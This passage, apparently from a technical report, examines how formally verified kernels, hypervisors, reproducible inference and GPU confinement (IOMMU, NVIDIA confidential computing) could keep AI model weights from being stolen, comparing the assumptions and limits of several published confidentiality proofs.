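Outsiders can inspect the AutoCorrode library, but it contains only the tools and some teaching examples, so checking it would not show how strong the theorem about the engine is. They can also read a white paper about the engine, which according to Amazon Science covers the scope and assumptions in more detail. At PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference, the team gave a tutorial with an hour of exercises on proving confidentiality, using examples from the project. These materials help people understand the method, but they are not enough to rerun the engine's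 proofs.

If AWS released the proof files, checking the logic would be easy. Isabelle is free, and it checked the quarter-million-line version in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Reviewers would then have to read the definitions, which is harder. Isabelle accepts whatever definition of an observer it is given, and a company that writes its own specification has an incentive to write one that its product can meet. Experts from outside the company, or at least outside the team, are more likely to notice if the specification allows too much information to be released.

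Reviewers would also need evidence that AWS's machines run the verified code. Attestation could provide this, but Wilson's slides cover it only for the software that customers load onto their virtual machines, not for the engine.

Wilson's slides list four items under the heading "Independent Validation of Our Claims". Three are AWS's own documents: the engine's white paper, an older white paper and the AWS terms of service. The fourth is a 2023 review by NCC Group, a security company, which found no gaps in the Nitro System's design that would undermine AWS's claims. The review covered the design of the administrative interfaces and the processes for managing them, and it appeared more than two years before AWS announced the engine. No independent assessment of the engine's proof seems to have appeared yet.

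There are good reasons to believe the proof exists and is serious work. The people behind it, including Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, have put their names to it in front of specialists. AWS would also risk its reputation if reviewers later found the theorem trivial. But these are reasons to trust AWS, and a machine-checked proof is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

Other companies have published more than AWS. BlueRock maintains a hypervisor called NOVA and publishes its specification and proofs in a public repository, according to Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026), although the project is still experimental. Google DeepMind released the proof files for its verification of the encryption code in Signal, a messaging app. As Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's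 encryption protocol* explains, the proof covers the compiled Arm program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. It shows that the code follows its specification, which is a different property from noninterference. Still, this example suggests that AWS could publish its proof and eventually remove its assumption about the Rust compiler.

### Graviton5 and AI accelerators

No machine with a GPU or AI accelerator appears to run under the engine. The first two machine types with Graviton5, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose servers, which Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances* describes as suited to databases and web applications. In December 2026, AWS announced six more types with extra memory, storage or network capacity. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* mentions no accelerator in any of the six and treats Trainium, AWS's own AI chip, as a separate product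 line.

AWS's marketing makes this easy to miss because it uses the name Nitro for the whole family of hardware and software. AWSInsider (2024) quoted the company as saying that no Amazon employee has any mechanism to access data that customers send to a GPU or accelerator. That claim is about how AWS designed its machines, and AWS made it before announcing the engine. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS's chief executive promoted Nvidia GPU machines with "enhanced security through Nitro" at the December 2026 event. A company that rents one of these machines for its model weights shouldn't assume that the engine's theorem applies to that machine.

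A weight server without a GPU could run under the engine today. One of the new Graviton5 instance types has up to 3 TB of main memory, enough for a terabyte of weights. But such a server would probably be too slow for a frontier model with many users, because a model has to reread its weights for each token it generates, and main memory is much slower than an accelerator's memory. The engine also couldn't stop a thief who had planted code in the inference program, because a virtual machine can send its own data over its own network connection.

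## What a noninterference policy could say about weights and outputs

A useful weight server can't satisfy plain noninterference between its weights and the network, because its answers depend on the weights. The proofs for Komodo, SeKVM and the Nitro Isolation Engine handle this kind of problem by exempting particular releases of information. seL4's proof instead uses a policy that specifies the routes along which information may flow. This suits a weight server because the policy identifies the only program allowed to release information.

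### Four domains

Suppose a weight server runs on a kernel with seL4's theorem and has four domains:

- W contains the inference program, the GPUs and the weights.
- R is the release component.
- N is the network software.
- M is the software that operators use.

Data derived from the weights may flow only from W to R and from R to N. Queries have to travel the opposite way, from N to R and from R to W. These inward flows don't open another route out of W, because W may still directly influence only R.

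Under this policy, no information about the weights reaches M, so operators can't read W's logs or inspect its memory after a crash. If they need logs, the designer could let R send them to M, but R would then have to filter logs as well as answers. Operators also can't replace the inference program while it is running, because that requires complete control over W, including the ability to read its memory. Updates have to wait for a restart, when seL4's initial program sets up the domains again. Whoever chooses the new version of R for that restart decides what the server can release.

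The choice of channels matters too, because seL4's policy follows from access rights. Suppose N reads answers from a page that belongs to R, and W can send R a notification when an answer is ready. N can then get information about R, and W can change R, so Murray and colleagues' rules allow W to influence N directly. To avoid this, the designer could have R repeatedly check a page that belongs to W instead.

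### Two orders of execution

As in the earlier three-domain example for seL4, the limit on what N learns depends on whether R runs before or after W. N's sources are the domains that had a permitted route to it during the run:

| Order of turns | Sources for N | Limit on what N learns about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| R, W, M, N | R, N | Nothing beyond what R already held |
| W, R, M, N | W, R, N | None |

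In the first order, R may still hold data from one of W's earlier turns, and the theorem allows R to pass that data on. In the second, the theorem holds whether R sends one word of an answer or the whole weights file.

A major benefit of this policy is that nobody has to trust the inference program. Even if a thief had planted code in W, the weights could reach the network only through R. Engineers would have to verify the kernel and R, but could change the inference program without redoing those proofs. This holds only if the GPUs can be confined to W, because the 2013 proof assumes that domains can't communicate through external devices.

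The drawback is that everything R lets through needs a separate argument. R receives input from W and N, both of which may be hostile, so R's code needs a correctness proof. If a bug let W take over R, W could send the weights straight to the network without violating the kernel's theorem.

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues describe two ways to establish what an intermediary like R can pass on. One is to trust a specification of the intermediary's behavior. The other is to prove a variant of noninterference called noninfluence, and to trust the relation that defines which states are indistinguishable. That relation shows which part of the system's state the intermediary may access. For a weight server, it could show that R reads only W's answer page and never the pages that hold the weights. But this wouldn't stop a hostile W from leaking the weights by copying them onto the answer page.

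A proof about R could at least establish a limit on how fast data gets out. Language models produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose R sends only tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 131,072, and no more than 10,000 a second. Each token can carry at most 17 bits, so a hostile W would need about 18 months to send a terabyte of weights, even if it used every answer to do so. If it used only answers to the thief's own queries, and those were 1% of the traffic, it would need about 150 years. The limit would do little to protect a 256-bit encryption key, which would fit in 16 tokens.

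### The same-answers specification

A stronger specification would restrict the content of the answers as well as their route. It could require that N see the same thing for any two sets of weights that give the same answers to the queries asked.

Let $answer(w, q)$ be the answer that a model with weights $w$ should give to query $q$, and let $view_N(w, Q)$ be everything N sees when the server receives the list of queries $Q$. For all weights $w$ and $w'$ and every list $Q$, if

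$answer(w, q) = answer(w', q)$ for every $q$ in $Q$,

then

$view_N(w, Q) = view_N(w', Q)$.

Suppose two sets of weights differ in a single bit, and the difference is too small to change any answer. A thief's code in W adds a space to the end of an answer when that bit is 1. The four-domain policy allows this, because the space goes through R. The same-answers specification forbids it, because N receives the space in one run and not in the other. The specification also covers error messages, the order in which answers arrive and anything else that N can observe.

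Even a server that met this specification would give something away, because authorised answers can themselves reveal information about a model.

The observation functions that Costanzo and colleagues used for mCertiKOS could express this specification, but the function must be chosen carefully. If it returned only the answers given so far, the condition on single steps would fail, because two models might give the same answers to the first ten queries and different answers to the eleventh. If it instead returned the answer to every possible query, the proof could succeed, but the policy would also allow the server to reveal answers to queries that nobody had made.

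The solution is to include the list of future queries in the model of the server's state. The function can then return the answers to exactly those queries, and the proof must cover every possible list. Costanzo and colleagues recommend treating inputs as part of the state, and seL4's model does something similar with a list of future timer interrupts.

Another of Costanzo and colleagues' examples shows why the proof itself would be much harder. In a shared calendar, each person may see when others are free but not what their appointments are. A program that finds a meeting time satisfies this policy because it never uses appointment details. An inference program has to compute with the weights, so the proof must show that it outputs the specified answer and nothing else.

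That would require a complete specification of inference, covering how the server turns text into tokens, performs the arithmetic and chooses each new token. It would also require a proof that the inference program and the GPU code follow this specification. The four-domain policy would then lose its main benefit, which is that W can be hostile, unless R could check the answers itself.

### Why the specification can't leave choices open

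Because of the refinement paradox, the specification can't leave open any choice that an observer can see. For a language model, even a small tolerance for rounding errors would create such a choice. Suppose "big" and "large" are almost equally likely as the next word, and the specification accepts either because rounding could favour either one. Code that picks "big" when some bit of the weights is 0 and "large" when it is 1 would satisfy the specification and leak one bit at every near tie. The specification therefore has to determine the exact result of the arithmetic.

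On a GPU, that result depends on the order of the additions, because computers store fractional numbers with limited precision. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A language model's usual calculations don't depend on which GPU core finishes first. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time. Many people had assumed that answers vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the company gives a different explanation.

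The main cause is batching. A server processes several users' queries together, and the GPU code may split up its sums differently depending on how many queries there are. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on the inference program SGLang changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems.

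In principle, a confidentiality proof could handle answers that depend on how queries are batched, because both of the runs it compares receive the same queries. But the specification would have to describe how the server forms batches, which depends on when each query arrives and how long earlier ones take, and the usual models leave out this kind of timing. It would be much simpler if each answer didn't depend on the batch.

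A model usually assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server samples one at random. If the specification allowed any random choice, a hostile W could choose tokens that encoded the weights. The random numbers therefore have to be an input that is the same in both runs. In practice, R could supply a seed, a number from which the server computes all its random numbers.

### Reproducible inference in 2025 and 2026

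Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to rewrite the GPU programs so that they add up each query's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. (These programs are also called kernels, but are unrelated to operating-system kernels.) SGLang and vLLM, another widely used inference program, have modes based on this idea. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company's method produced identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with an overhead of about 61.5%. SGLang's developers later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

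Other papers propose faster methods. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one query that must be reproducible can reduce the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, because every query in the batch then has to use the slower GPU programs. It instead generates text quickly, checks it afterwards and redoes any part that differs from the reproducible result. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast GPU programs but pads the work to fixed sizes, and its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant inference. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch, but doesn't guarantee the same result for different batch sizes.

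Detent removes most of the slowdown. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast GPU programs are already unaffected by the batch, and that the variation comes from how the server chooses among them. Detent finds the few values that this choice depends on and fixes them in advance. On four GPUs, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing reproducible modes. The tests included a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. But the guarantee holds only if each GPU program is itself unaffected by the batch, and Detent leaves that to the user.

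In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) came closest to what a confidentiality proof needs. They wrote an inference program and gave a partly machine-checked proof that its results are reproducible. Reproducibility here means that, for a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same text and initial sampler state get exactly the same scores for every possible next token, whatever other requests the server is handling and whatever earlier results it reuses.

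Qin and colleagues used Verus to prove that the scheduler and the cache of earlier results never change a request's scores, assuming that each GPU program's result for a request depends only on that request's input. A second tool, which uses Z3, checks this assumption. For matrix multiplication, it checks that a row goes through the same operations in the same order whether it is processed in a batch or alone.

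This amounts to noninterference between customers, meaning that one customer's scores and tokens can't depend on another's text. That guards against one customer's data appearing in another's answer. This property doesn't cover timing or the order in which the server handles requests.

Qin and colleagues' tests also suggest that a proof is worth having. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's reproducible mode passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, the reproducible modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons in every category. One cause was an attention program that changed its method depending on the longest request in the batch. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it was slower than both programs' standard modes.

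Vosti runs on one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models. Its proof assumes that the compiler for the GPU programs is correct and that certain values never become infinite or undefined. Even with these limits, verifying the engine alone took about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of code.

A more fundamental gap for weight security is that reproducible answers can be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine whose scores were always zero would satisfy their definition. So would an engine that always returned a thousand of its weights when it received a secret phrase. The proof establishes that the answer is some fixed function of the weights, the text and the sampler's state, but the same-answers specification also requires it to be the right function.

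Some tools do check what GPU programs compute. Qin and colleagues cite one called Volta, which compares optimised programs with reference versions. But Volta treats the numbers as exact, so it doesn't determine how they should be rounded, and a near tie could still leak a bit of information.

The work of 2025 and 2026 therefore removes much of the practical obstacle for text models, because reproducible answers no longer have to be slow. It doesn't yet provide a proof for a model spread over many GPUs. For image generators, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known equivalent remedy that has been evaluated.

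Reproducibility might also let a server check answers without trusting the inference program. R could hold each answer until a clean copy of the program on a second machine had recomputed it with the same seed, and release it only if the two matched. A thief would then have to plant code in both copies to hide weights in the answers. The second machine could process the finished text all at once, which is usually faster than generating it token by token, and Vosti's proof covers the claim that both methods give the same result. But the second machine would also hold the weights, so it would need the same protection as the first.

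## GPUs, direct memory access and drivers

In the four-domain policy, the GPUs belong to W, the domain that runs the model. Data derived from the weights may leave W only through the release component R. The GPUs make this hard to guarantee because they hold most of the weights and can move data without any action by the CPU.

### The route of the weights

A company would normally store the weights as an encrypted file on a disk or a storage server. When the weight server starts, a disk controller or network card copies the encrypted file into main memory by DMA, and the CPU decrypts it. The GPU driver then gives the GPU the addresses of the decrypted data. The GPU reads the data by DMA over PCIe and stores it in its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the GPU chip.

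A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of NVIDIA's B200 GPU as 183 GB. A machine with eight of them has 1,464 GB, so each GPU could hold 125 GB of weights and have 58 GB left for queries in progress. According to Supermicro's *Secure AI*, the newer B300 has 288 GB, so eight have 2,304 GB. The same model would need 13 of the older H100 GPUs, which have 80 GB each, and therefore two machines.

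Main memory never has to hold the whole terabyte. If the server decrypts the file in 1 GB pieces and erases each piece once a GPU has it, main memory holds at most a thousandth of the weights at any time, and none after loading. None of the formal models behind the seL4, mCertiKOS, Komodo and SeKVM proofs describes the memory inside a GPU, so the proofs leave out nearly all of the weights.

While the server answers queries, the weights normally stay where they are. Each GPU does part of the arithmetic, and the GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. If a model is spread over several machines, network cards carry these results. The cards may also carry the weights, for example when a new machine copies them from one that is already running.

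A proof about the CPU can still help if the GPUs count as part of W. Anything a GPU writes into W's memory is then W's data, which the kernel already keeps from other domains. But the GPU must have no other way to pass data out of W, which depends on the controls on DMA and on every other connection the GPU has.

### Forbidding DMA or verifying the driver

seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that devices with DMA are absent or behave correctly, but nothing in the kernel makes this true. In 2015 a user of the seL4 mailing list described how it could fail. A driver that controls a disk controller could give it any physical address, and the controller would write the disk's contents there. Gerwin (2015), an seL4 developer, replied that the kernel can't in general prevent this, so whoever builds the system has to make sure the assumption holds.

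The simplest way to handle DMA is to give programs no access to any device that uses it. Gerwin said this is sometimes enough for simple systems that only keep programs apart, but it rules out a GPU server.

Another way is to verify the driver by proving that every address it gives the GPU belongs to W. *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* (Wu, Tian and Kim, 2023) puts nouveau, an open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs, at 209,000 lines of code and AMD's Linux driver at 1.79 million. Even nouveau is about 24 times the size of seL4. If its specification were also about 24 times the size of seL4's, Heiser's rule suggests that the proof would take more than 500 times the effort.

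NVIDIA publishes the source code for the part of its driver that runs inside the operating-system kernel, but not for the part that runs inside each program and prepares most of the GPU's work. Even a correct driver would not be enough to ensure confidentiality, because the GPU's firmware carries out the driver's requests and could access addresses the driver did not request.

A smaller proof might cover a wrapper around the driver rather than the driver itself. The seL4 Foundation accepts this approach for drivers that could halt some machines by writing to the wrong device register, if a verified component checks each access. A wrapper for a GPU would have to find every memory address in the driver's commands, which is difficult because NVIDIA publishes little about how its GPUs work.

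### Confining the GPU with an IOMMU

An IOMMU offers a way to avoid verifying the driver. If a hypervisor uses it to restrict the GPU to chosen parts of memory, as *SGXIO* (2017) describes for devices in general, a faulty or malicious driver can use the GPU to read or write only those parts. Server hardware already supports this, and NVIDIA requires it for assigning a GPU directly to a virtual machine.

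The SeKVM team proved the central facts for Arm's version of this hardware. In general, let $owner(p)$ be the domain that owns physical page $p$, and $owner(d)$ the domain that owns device $d$. Let $reach(d)$ be the set of pages that $d$ can access, whether through its current address tables or through an old translation that the IOMMU still has in its cache. The kernel must ensure that

$p \in reach(d) \Rightarrow owner(p) = owner(d)$ for every $d$ and $p$.

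The proof has to show that this is true when the machine starts and that every operation preserves it:

- At startup, no device can reach any memory until the kernel has set up its table.
- The kernel adds a page to a device's table only if the same domain owns both.
- The kernel removes a page from the table, and clears old translations, before the page changes owner.
- A device loses access to its old owner's pages before it gets a new owner.
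- Only the kernel can change the tables or the IOMMU's control registers.

Most of the difficulty is in taking pages back. Suppose W has finished with page 500, which its GPU could reach, and the kernel wants to give the page to the network software N. The kernel must take these steps in order:

1. Remove page 500 from the GPU's table.
2. Order the IOMMU to discard any old translation for page 500.
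3. Wait until the IOMMU confirms this and any transfer already in progress has finished.
4. Fill the page with zeros.
5. Record N as the new owner and add the page to N's tables.

If the kernel zeroed the page before step 3, the GPU could write weights into it afterwards, and N could read them. If the kernel skipped step 2, the GPU could write to N's memory until the old translation was gone. Waiting for the IOMMU takes time, so Linux can be configured to clear old translations in batches. This is faster, but a page may change owner while a device can still access it.

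Once these facts are proved, the GPU's memory accesses, like those of W's own program, can read and change only W's pages. The unwinding argument for W's program then also covers the GPU's effect on main memory.

The proof still has to assume that every DMA request passes through the IOMMU and carries the true identity of the device that sent it, which the IOMMU uses to choose a table. It also has to assume that the IOMMU follows its tables exactly, and that its confirmation in step 3 means no old access can still arrive. Finally, it has to assume that the IOMMU filters interrupts, which a PCIe device sends by writing to a special address.

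### Ways around the IOMMU

A PCIe feature called Address Translation Services lets a device get address translations from the IOMMU, store them, and mark later requests as already translated. The IOMMU normally lets these requests through without looking up the address again. A malicious device could mark any address as translated, so the kernel must turn this feature off or trust the GPU. *A Least-Privilege Memory Protection Model for Modern Hardware* (2019) cites several papers on weaknesses in IOMMU protection, including *Thunderclap*, a study by Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues of attacks by untrustworthy devices.

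PCIe devices can also send data to each other directly. If a GPU and a network card are connected to the same PCIe switch, a request from one to the other may never reach the IOMMU, which is on the CPU's side of the switch. Many switches can be set to route such requests through the IOMMU first. A proof for a weight server would have to include those settings as well as the IOMMU's tables.

NVLink is a separate network that the IOMMU doesn't control. This doesn't matter if every GPU on it belongs to W. If some belong to another domain, protection depends on the NVLink switches and the GPUs themselves.

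Network cards are the most serious problem for the four-domain policy. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory without copying the data through main memory, which speeds up models that run on several machines. It also creates a route from W to the network that bypasses R. At 400 gigabits per second, a card could send out a terabyte of weights in 20 seconds.

The designer could use two network cards. One would belong to N, have access only to N's memory, and connect to the outside world. The other would belong to W and connect only to other weight servers, over a separate network. That network's switches and the other machines would also be part of W, so a theorem about one kernel could no longer cover the whole domain. Demand for connecting GPUs directly to networks is growing. In October 2026, NVIDIA wrote that GPU applications increasingly need the GPU, rather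 than the host, to control networking.

Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to restart the machine, update firmware and check its hardware. It has its own memory and network connection, and it works even when the main operating system has crashed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) warns that the effects can be "catastrophic" if the wrong person gets access to the controller. According to the paper, in NVIDIA's confidential mode the GPU gives the controller only anonymous information about its own health, and disables the debugging port that engineers use to inspect a chip. A weight server with a verified kernel could use this mode for these restrictions alone.

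The GPU's firmware runs on several small processors inside it, one of which manages the GPU's memory and other resources. NVIDIA says its GPUs have authenticated their startup firmware since the Volta generation, which makes it hard for a thief to install a modified version. But authentication shows only that the firmware came from NVIDIA, so a mistake in it could still leak data. NVIDIA also encrypts some firmware, so outsiders can't easily look for such mistakes. If the GPU is confined to W, malicious firmware is in the same position as malicious code in the inference program.

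Weights stay in GPU memory until something overwrites them. If the inference program crashes and the machine restarts with different software, that software may be able to read what is left. By default, NVIDIA's driver requires a GPU to be reset before it is moved from one group of NVLink-connected GPUs to another. The kernel can trigger a reset but can't verify that the GPU has erased all of its memory, so a proof would also have to assume that the hardware and firmware erase it.

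### Dedicated and shared GPUs

These problems are easier to solve on a server that runs a single model. The designer can give whole GPUs to W permanently and put the driver, the GPU software and the inference program in the same domain. None of them has to be correct for the confinement to work. A bug that lets one GPU program read another's memory gives a thief nothing new, because both programs are already in W and are allowed to use the weights. The designer still has to close off the GPU's other connections.

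On a shared GPU, the same bug could expose the weights. Suppose a company's model uses half of a GPU's memory and a customer's program uses the other half. The IOMMU can't separate them, because neither program's accesses to GPU memory pass through it. The GPU separates them with its own page tables, which the driver normally manages. Wu and colleagues describe how an attacker who controls the driver could add the victim's pages to the attacker's own table and read them.

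A confidentiality proof for a shared GPU would therefore have to cover the driver or whatever else controls those tables, along with the GPU's address translation, its firmware and the clearing of memory between programs. Timing would also be harder to deal with because the programs share caches. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found cache-based leaks on NVIDIA GPUs and isolation problems in the company's feature for dividing a GPU among users.

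Dedicating GPUs to a frontier model wastes little capacity, because the model fills most of their memory. Sharing GPUs makes more sense for small models. A company that lets customers run their own GPU code, for instance to modify a model, should give that code separate GPUs or treat it as part of W.

### How GPU confidential computing works

NVIDIA's confidential computing addresses a different threat from the four-domain policy. It protects a virtual machine and its GPUs from the host, including the hypervisor and the people who administer the machine. NVIDIA introduced it with the Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and extended it with Blackwell, which includes the B200. Loading weights in this mode works as follows:

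1. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never has. Intel and AMD each have their own technology for this.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and blocks outside access to a protected region of its memory and to most of its control registers.
3. The driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, and the GPU's firmware agree on secret keys.
4. The virtual machine checks a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings, comparing up to 64 measurements with values that NVIDIA publishes.
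5. The virtual machine encrypts the weights again and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of main memory that the host can read.
6. The GPU copies the encrypted data from the bounce buffer, decrypts it and stores the weights in its protected region.

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured about 10 GB per second for these transfers. One CPU core per GPU does the encryption, which limits the speed. Eight GPUs loading 125 GB each at the same time therefore need at least 12.5 seconds. Asad and Grunseid also found that serving a large model on four or eight B200s was about 1.5% to 3% slower in confidential mode, or 30% to 40% slower with poorly configured software.

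Blackwell GPUs can avoid the bounce buffer if the CPU supports newer PCIe standards. The PCIe hardware then encrypts the connection, and the GPU can access the virtual machine's private memory directly. This is faster, but the virtual machine has to trust the GPU with more of its memory.

Support for large models is recent. According to release notes from August 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), a confidential virtual machine could use only one B200 GPU, which has far too little memory for a terabyte of weights. Asad and Grunseid used eight in tests published in June 2026. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs for the next generation, Vera Rubin.

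| Where the weights or data are | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Transfers between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Transfers between GPUs over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access control, not encrypted | Sources disagree, probably the same |
| Network card's direct access to GPU memory | Not supported | Not supported as of August 2025 |

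### Whether weights in GPU memory are encrypted

Asad and Grunseid say that model weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the Blackwell B100 introduced memory encryption, which the H100 lacked. But *CloakLM* (2026) says that the weights are in plaintext on both generations, and that the GPU only controls which programs may read them. It argues that encrypting HBM would slow the GPU down too much, because every step of inference reads the weights.

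The evidence suggests that data in the GPU's HBM is in plaintext. Asad and Grunseid measured performance and took the security claims as given. *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared before its authors could test a B100 in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues, who examined the H100 closely, say that code and data must ultimately be in plaintext in the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's white paper describes encryption on every path into and out of the GPU, but its only hint that the HBM itself is encrypted is an unexplained reference to keys for "GPU memories". The company's 2025 release notes explicitly mention memory encryption for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package, but not for the B200.

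Encrypting the GPU's memory would probably do little to prevent theft through software. Memory encryption normally happens in the circuit between the processor and its memory, so a program that the GPU wrongly allows to read the weights would receive them already decrypted. Encryption would help against someone who could tap the connections to the HBM chips. Gu and colleagues call this kind of attack difficult and likely to destroy the GPU, and NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its confidential mode is meant to stop.

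### What remains unverified

NVIDIA's design relies on a firewall in the GPU that blocks the host's access to the GPU's registers. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading its entire 16 MB register space in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential mode, only 1,042 registers (0.02%) did. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of its registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the exposed ones are harmless.

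They also examined how data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. The driver sends commands to the GPU's management processor through a queue in memory that the host can access. The commands are encrypted, but the queue's position markers aren't, so a malicious host can see when the driver sends commands and may be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them. The commands that erase GPU memory are signed to prevent tampering, but the signals that report completion aren't. None of these flaws is known to expose weights, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

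Gu and colleagues could not assess the path that carries the weights. Programs normally load weights through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. The relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could only reason about how it ought to protect this data. Asad and Grunseid provide some indirect evidence that it does. While moving 8.25 GiB from a GPU to the CPU, they recorded 17,505 decryption calls that processed 8.44 GiB in total. That is enough to account for all of the data, but it doesn't prove that no other route exists.

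The confidential virtual machine must also be trustworthy. Gu and colleagues say that anyone who takes it over effectively defeats the GPU's protection too, because the virtual machine contains the GPU driver and the keys. NVIDIA's confidential mode therefore doesn't stop a thief who has planted code in the inference program. That code can send the weights out over the virtual machine's network connection, as it could under SeKVM or the Nitro Isolation Engine.

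A designer could combine the two approaches. A verified kernel or hypervisor beneath the confidential virtual machine would let it communicate only with R, and encryption would protect the weights on the connections between chips. But the kernel's proof would have to account for the bounce buffer, which the kernel can read, and the host could no longer inspect what W sends to its own GPUs.

No published machine-checked confidentiality proof appears to cover a GPU, its firmware or a production GPU driver. The closest result is GEVisor, a hypervisor of about 3,800 lines that Wu and colleagues built to protect data moving between an Intel SGX enclave and an ordinary NVIDIA GPU. It treats the operating system and the GPU driver as attackers. When an enclave sets up its GPU buffers, GEVisor records their addresses and blocks other programs from using them. It also tracks which enclave owns each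 area of GPU memory and checks the driver's attempts to access it.

Wu and colleagues used Dafny to prove noninterference for GEVisor's design, with a malicious GPU driver as the observer. The proof compares two runs at the beginning and end of each exchange with the GPU. They then checked the C code with CBMC, a tool that examines every possible execution up to a fixed number of loop repetitions. CBMC checks one run at a time, so they joined the program to a renamed copy of itself and checked that the two copies agreed. CBMC couldn't handle the page-table lookup code, which loops over an entire table, so the team reviewed that code by hand.

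That review covers an important part of the system, because GEVisor would protect the wrong memory if it looked up the wrong address. The proof also assumes that the GPU and its firmware are correct, and it excludes side channels and physical attacks. The test GPU had 6 GB of memory and came from a generation without NVIDIA's confidential mode. GEVisor shows that researchers can apply noninterference to the connection between a CPU and a GPU without verifying the driver, but the theorem assumes that the GPU will keep the weights secret once they arrive.

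## The other assumptions compared, and what the proofs cost

The confidentiality proofs depend on many assumptions besides those about the GPU. This table compares the six cases, with NiStar representing the systems that the Nickel team verified.

| System | Property proved | Lowest level reached | Cores | Permitted releases | Devices | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Nonleakage with permitted routes | C code, or the binary on some architectures | One | Anything along a permitted route | DMA absent or harmless | Assembly, boot code, timing |
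| mCertiKOS | Noninterference between processes | Assembly | One | None | Outside the model | Communication, timing |
| Komodo | Confidentiality and integrity for each call | Assembly | One | Exit values, exception types, use of spare pages | Hardware keeps them out of enclave memory | Boot code, side channels, leaks by enclaves |
| NiStar | Intransitive noninterference | LLVM IR | One | Whatever the owner of a tag sends out | Drivers must poll | Assembly, startup code, timing |
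| SeKVM | Noninterference between virtual machines and host | C and assembly, separately | Several | Shared pages, some registers, power requests | SMMU confines them | Compiler, side channels, leaks by guests |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Noninterference up to permitted flows | Rust code | Up to 192 | Not listed in AWS's summaries | PCI management not yet proved | Compiler, timing, parts of the engine |

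A weight server would need a proof that combines seL4's permitted routes with SeKVM's support for several cores and confinement of devices, and none of the six proofs has all three.

### Restrictions a weight server could accept now

seL4's theorem requires a configuration that only a restart can change. This would be awkward on a desktop computer, but a weight server runs the same few programs for weeks, and its operators can send queries to another server during a restart. The assumption of a fixed configuration therefore already holds for a weight server.

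The fixed schedule does slow token generation somewhat. Suppose the four domains take turns of 1 millisecond each on one core. If the GPUs finish a token just after W's turn ends, they wait 3 milliseconds before W can give them more work. At 20 milliseconds per token, that is a delay of up to 15%. The designer could shorten the wait by giving W more of the turns.

The theorem also holds only if device interrupts are disabled, so drivers have to poll. This is a minor restriction for the network, since many fast network programs already poll their cards to avoid wasting time on an interrupt for every packet. Queries are mostly text, so the card's buffer can easily hold those that arrive while another domain is running.

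Polling is harder for the GPU driver, which relies on interrupts from its devices. If W runs Linux as a guest, a small program in W could poll the GPUs and send the guest simulated interrupts. Somebody would have to write that program, but it would need no confidentiality proof because it would be part of W.

### Assumptions that more proof could remove

One core would probably struggle to keep eight GPUs busy while also handling the network and the release component. seL4's proof covers only one core, but the SeKVM team has shown that a confidentiality theorem can cover several, so this assumption could hold after further proof.

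However, using several cores would make timing channels harder to close. When domains take turns on one core, the kernel can clear the hardware's leftover state between turns. If the network software N runs on one core while W runs on another, the kernel has no chance to clear the state they share, so the hardware has to divide the outer cache and the memory bandwidth between them.

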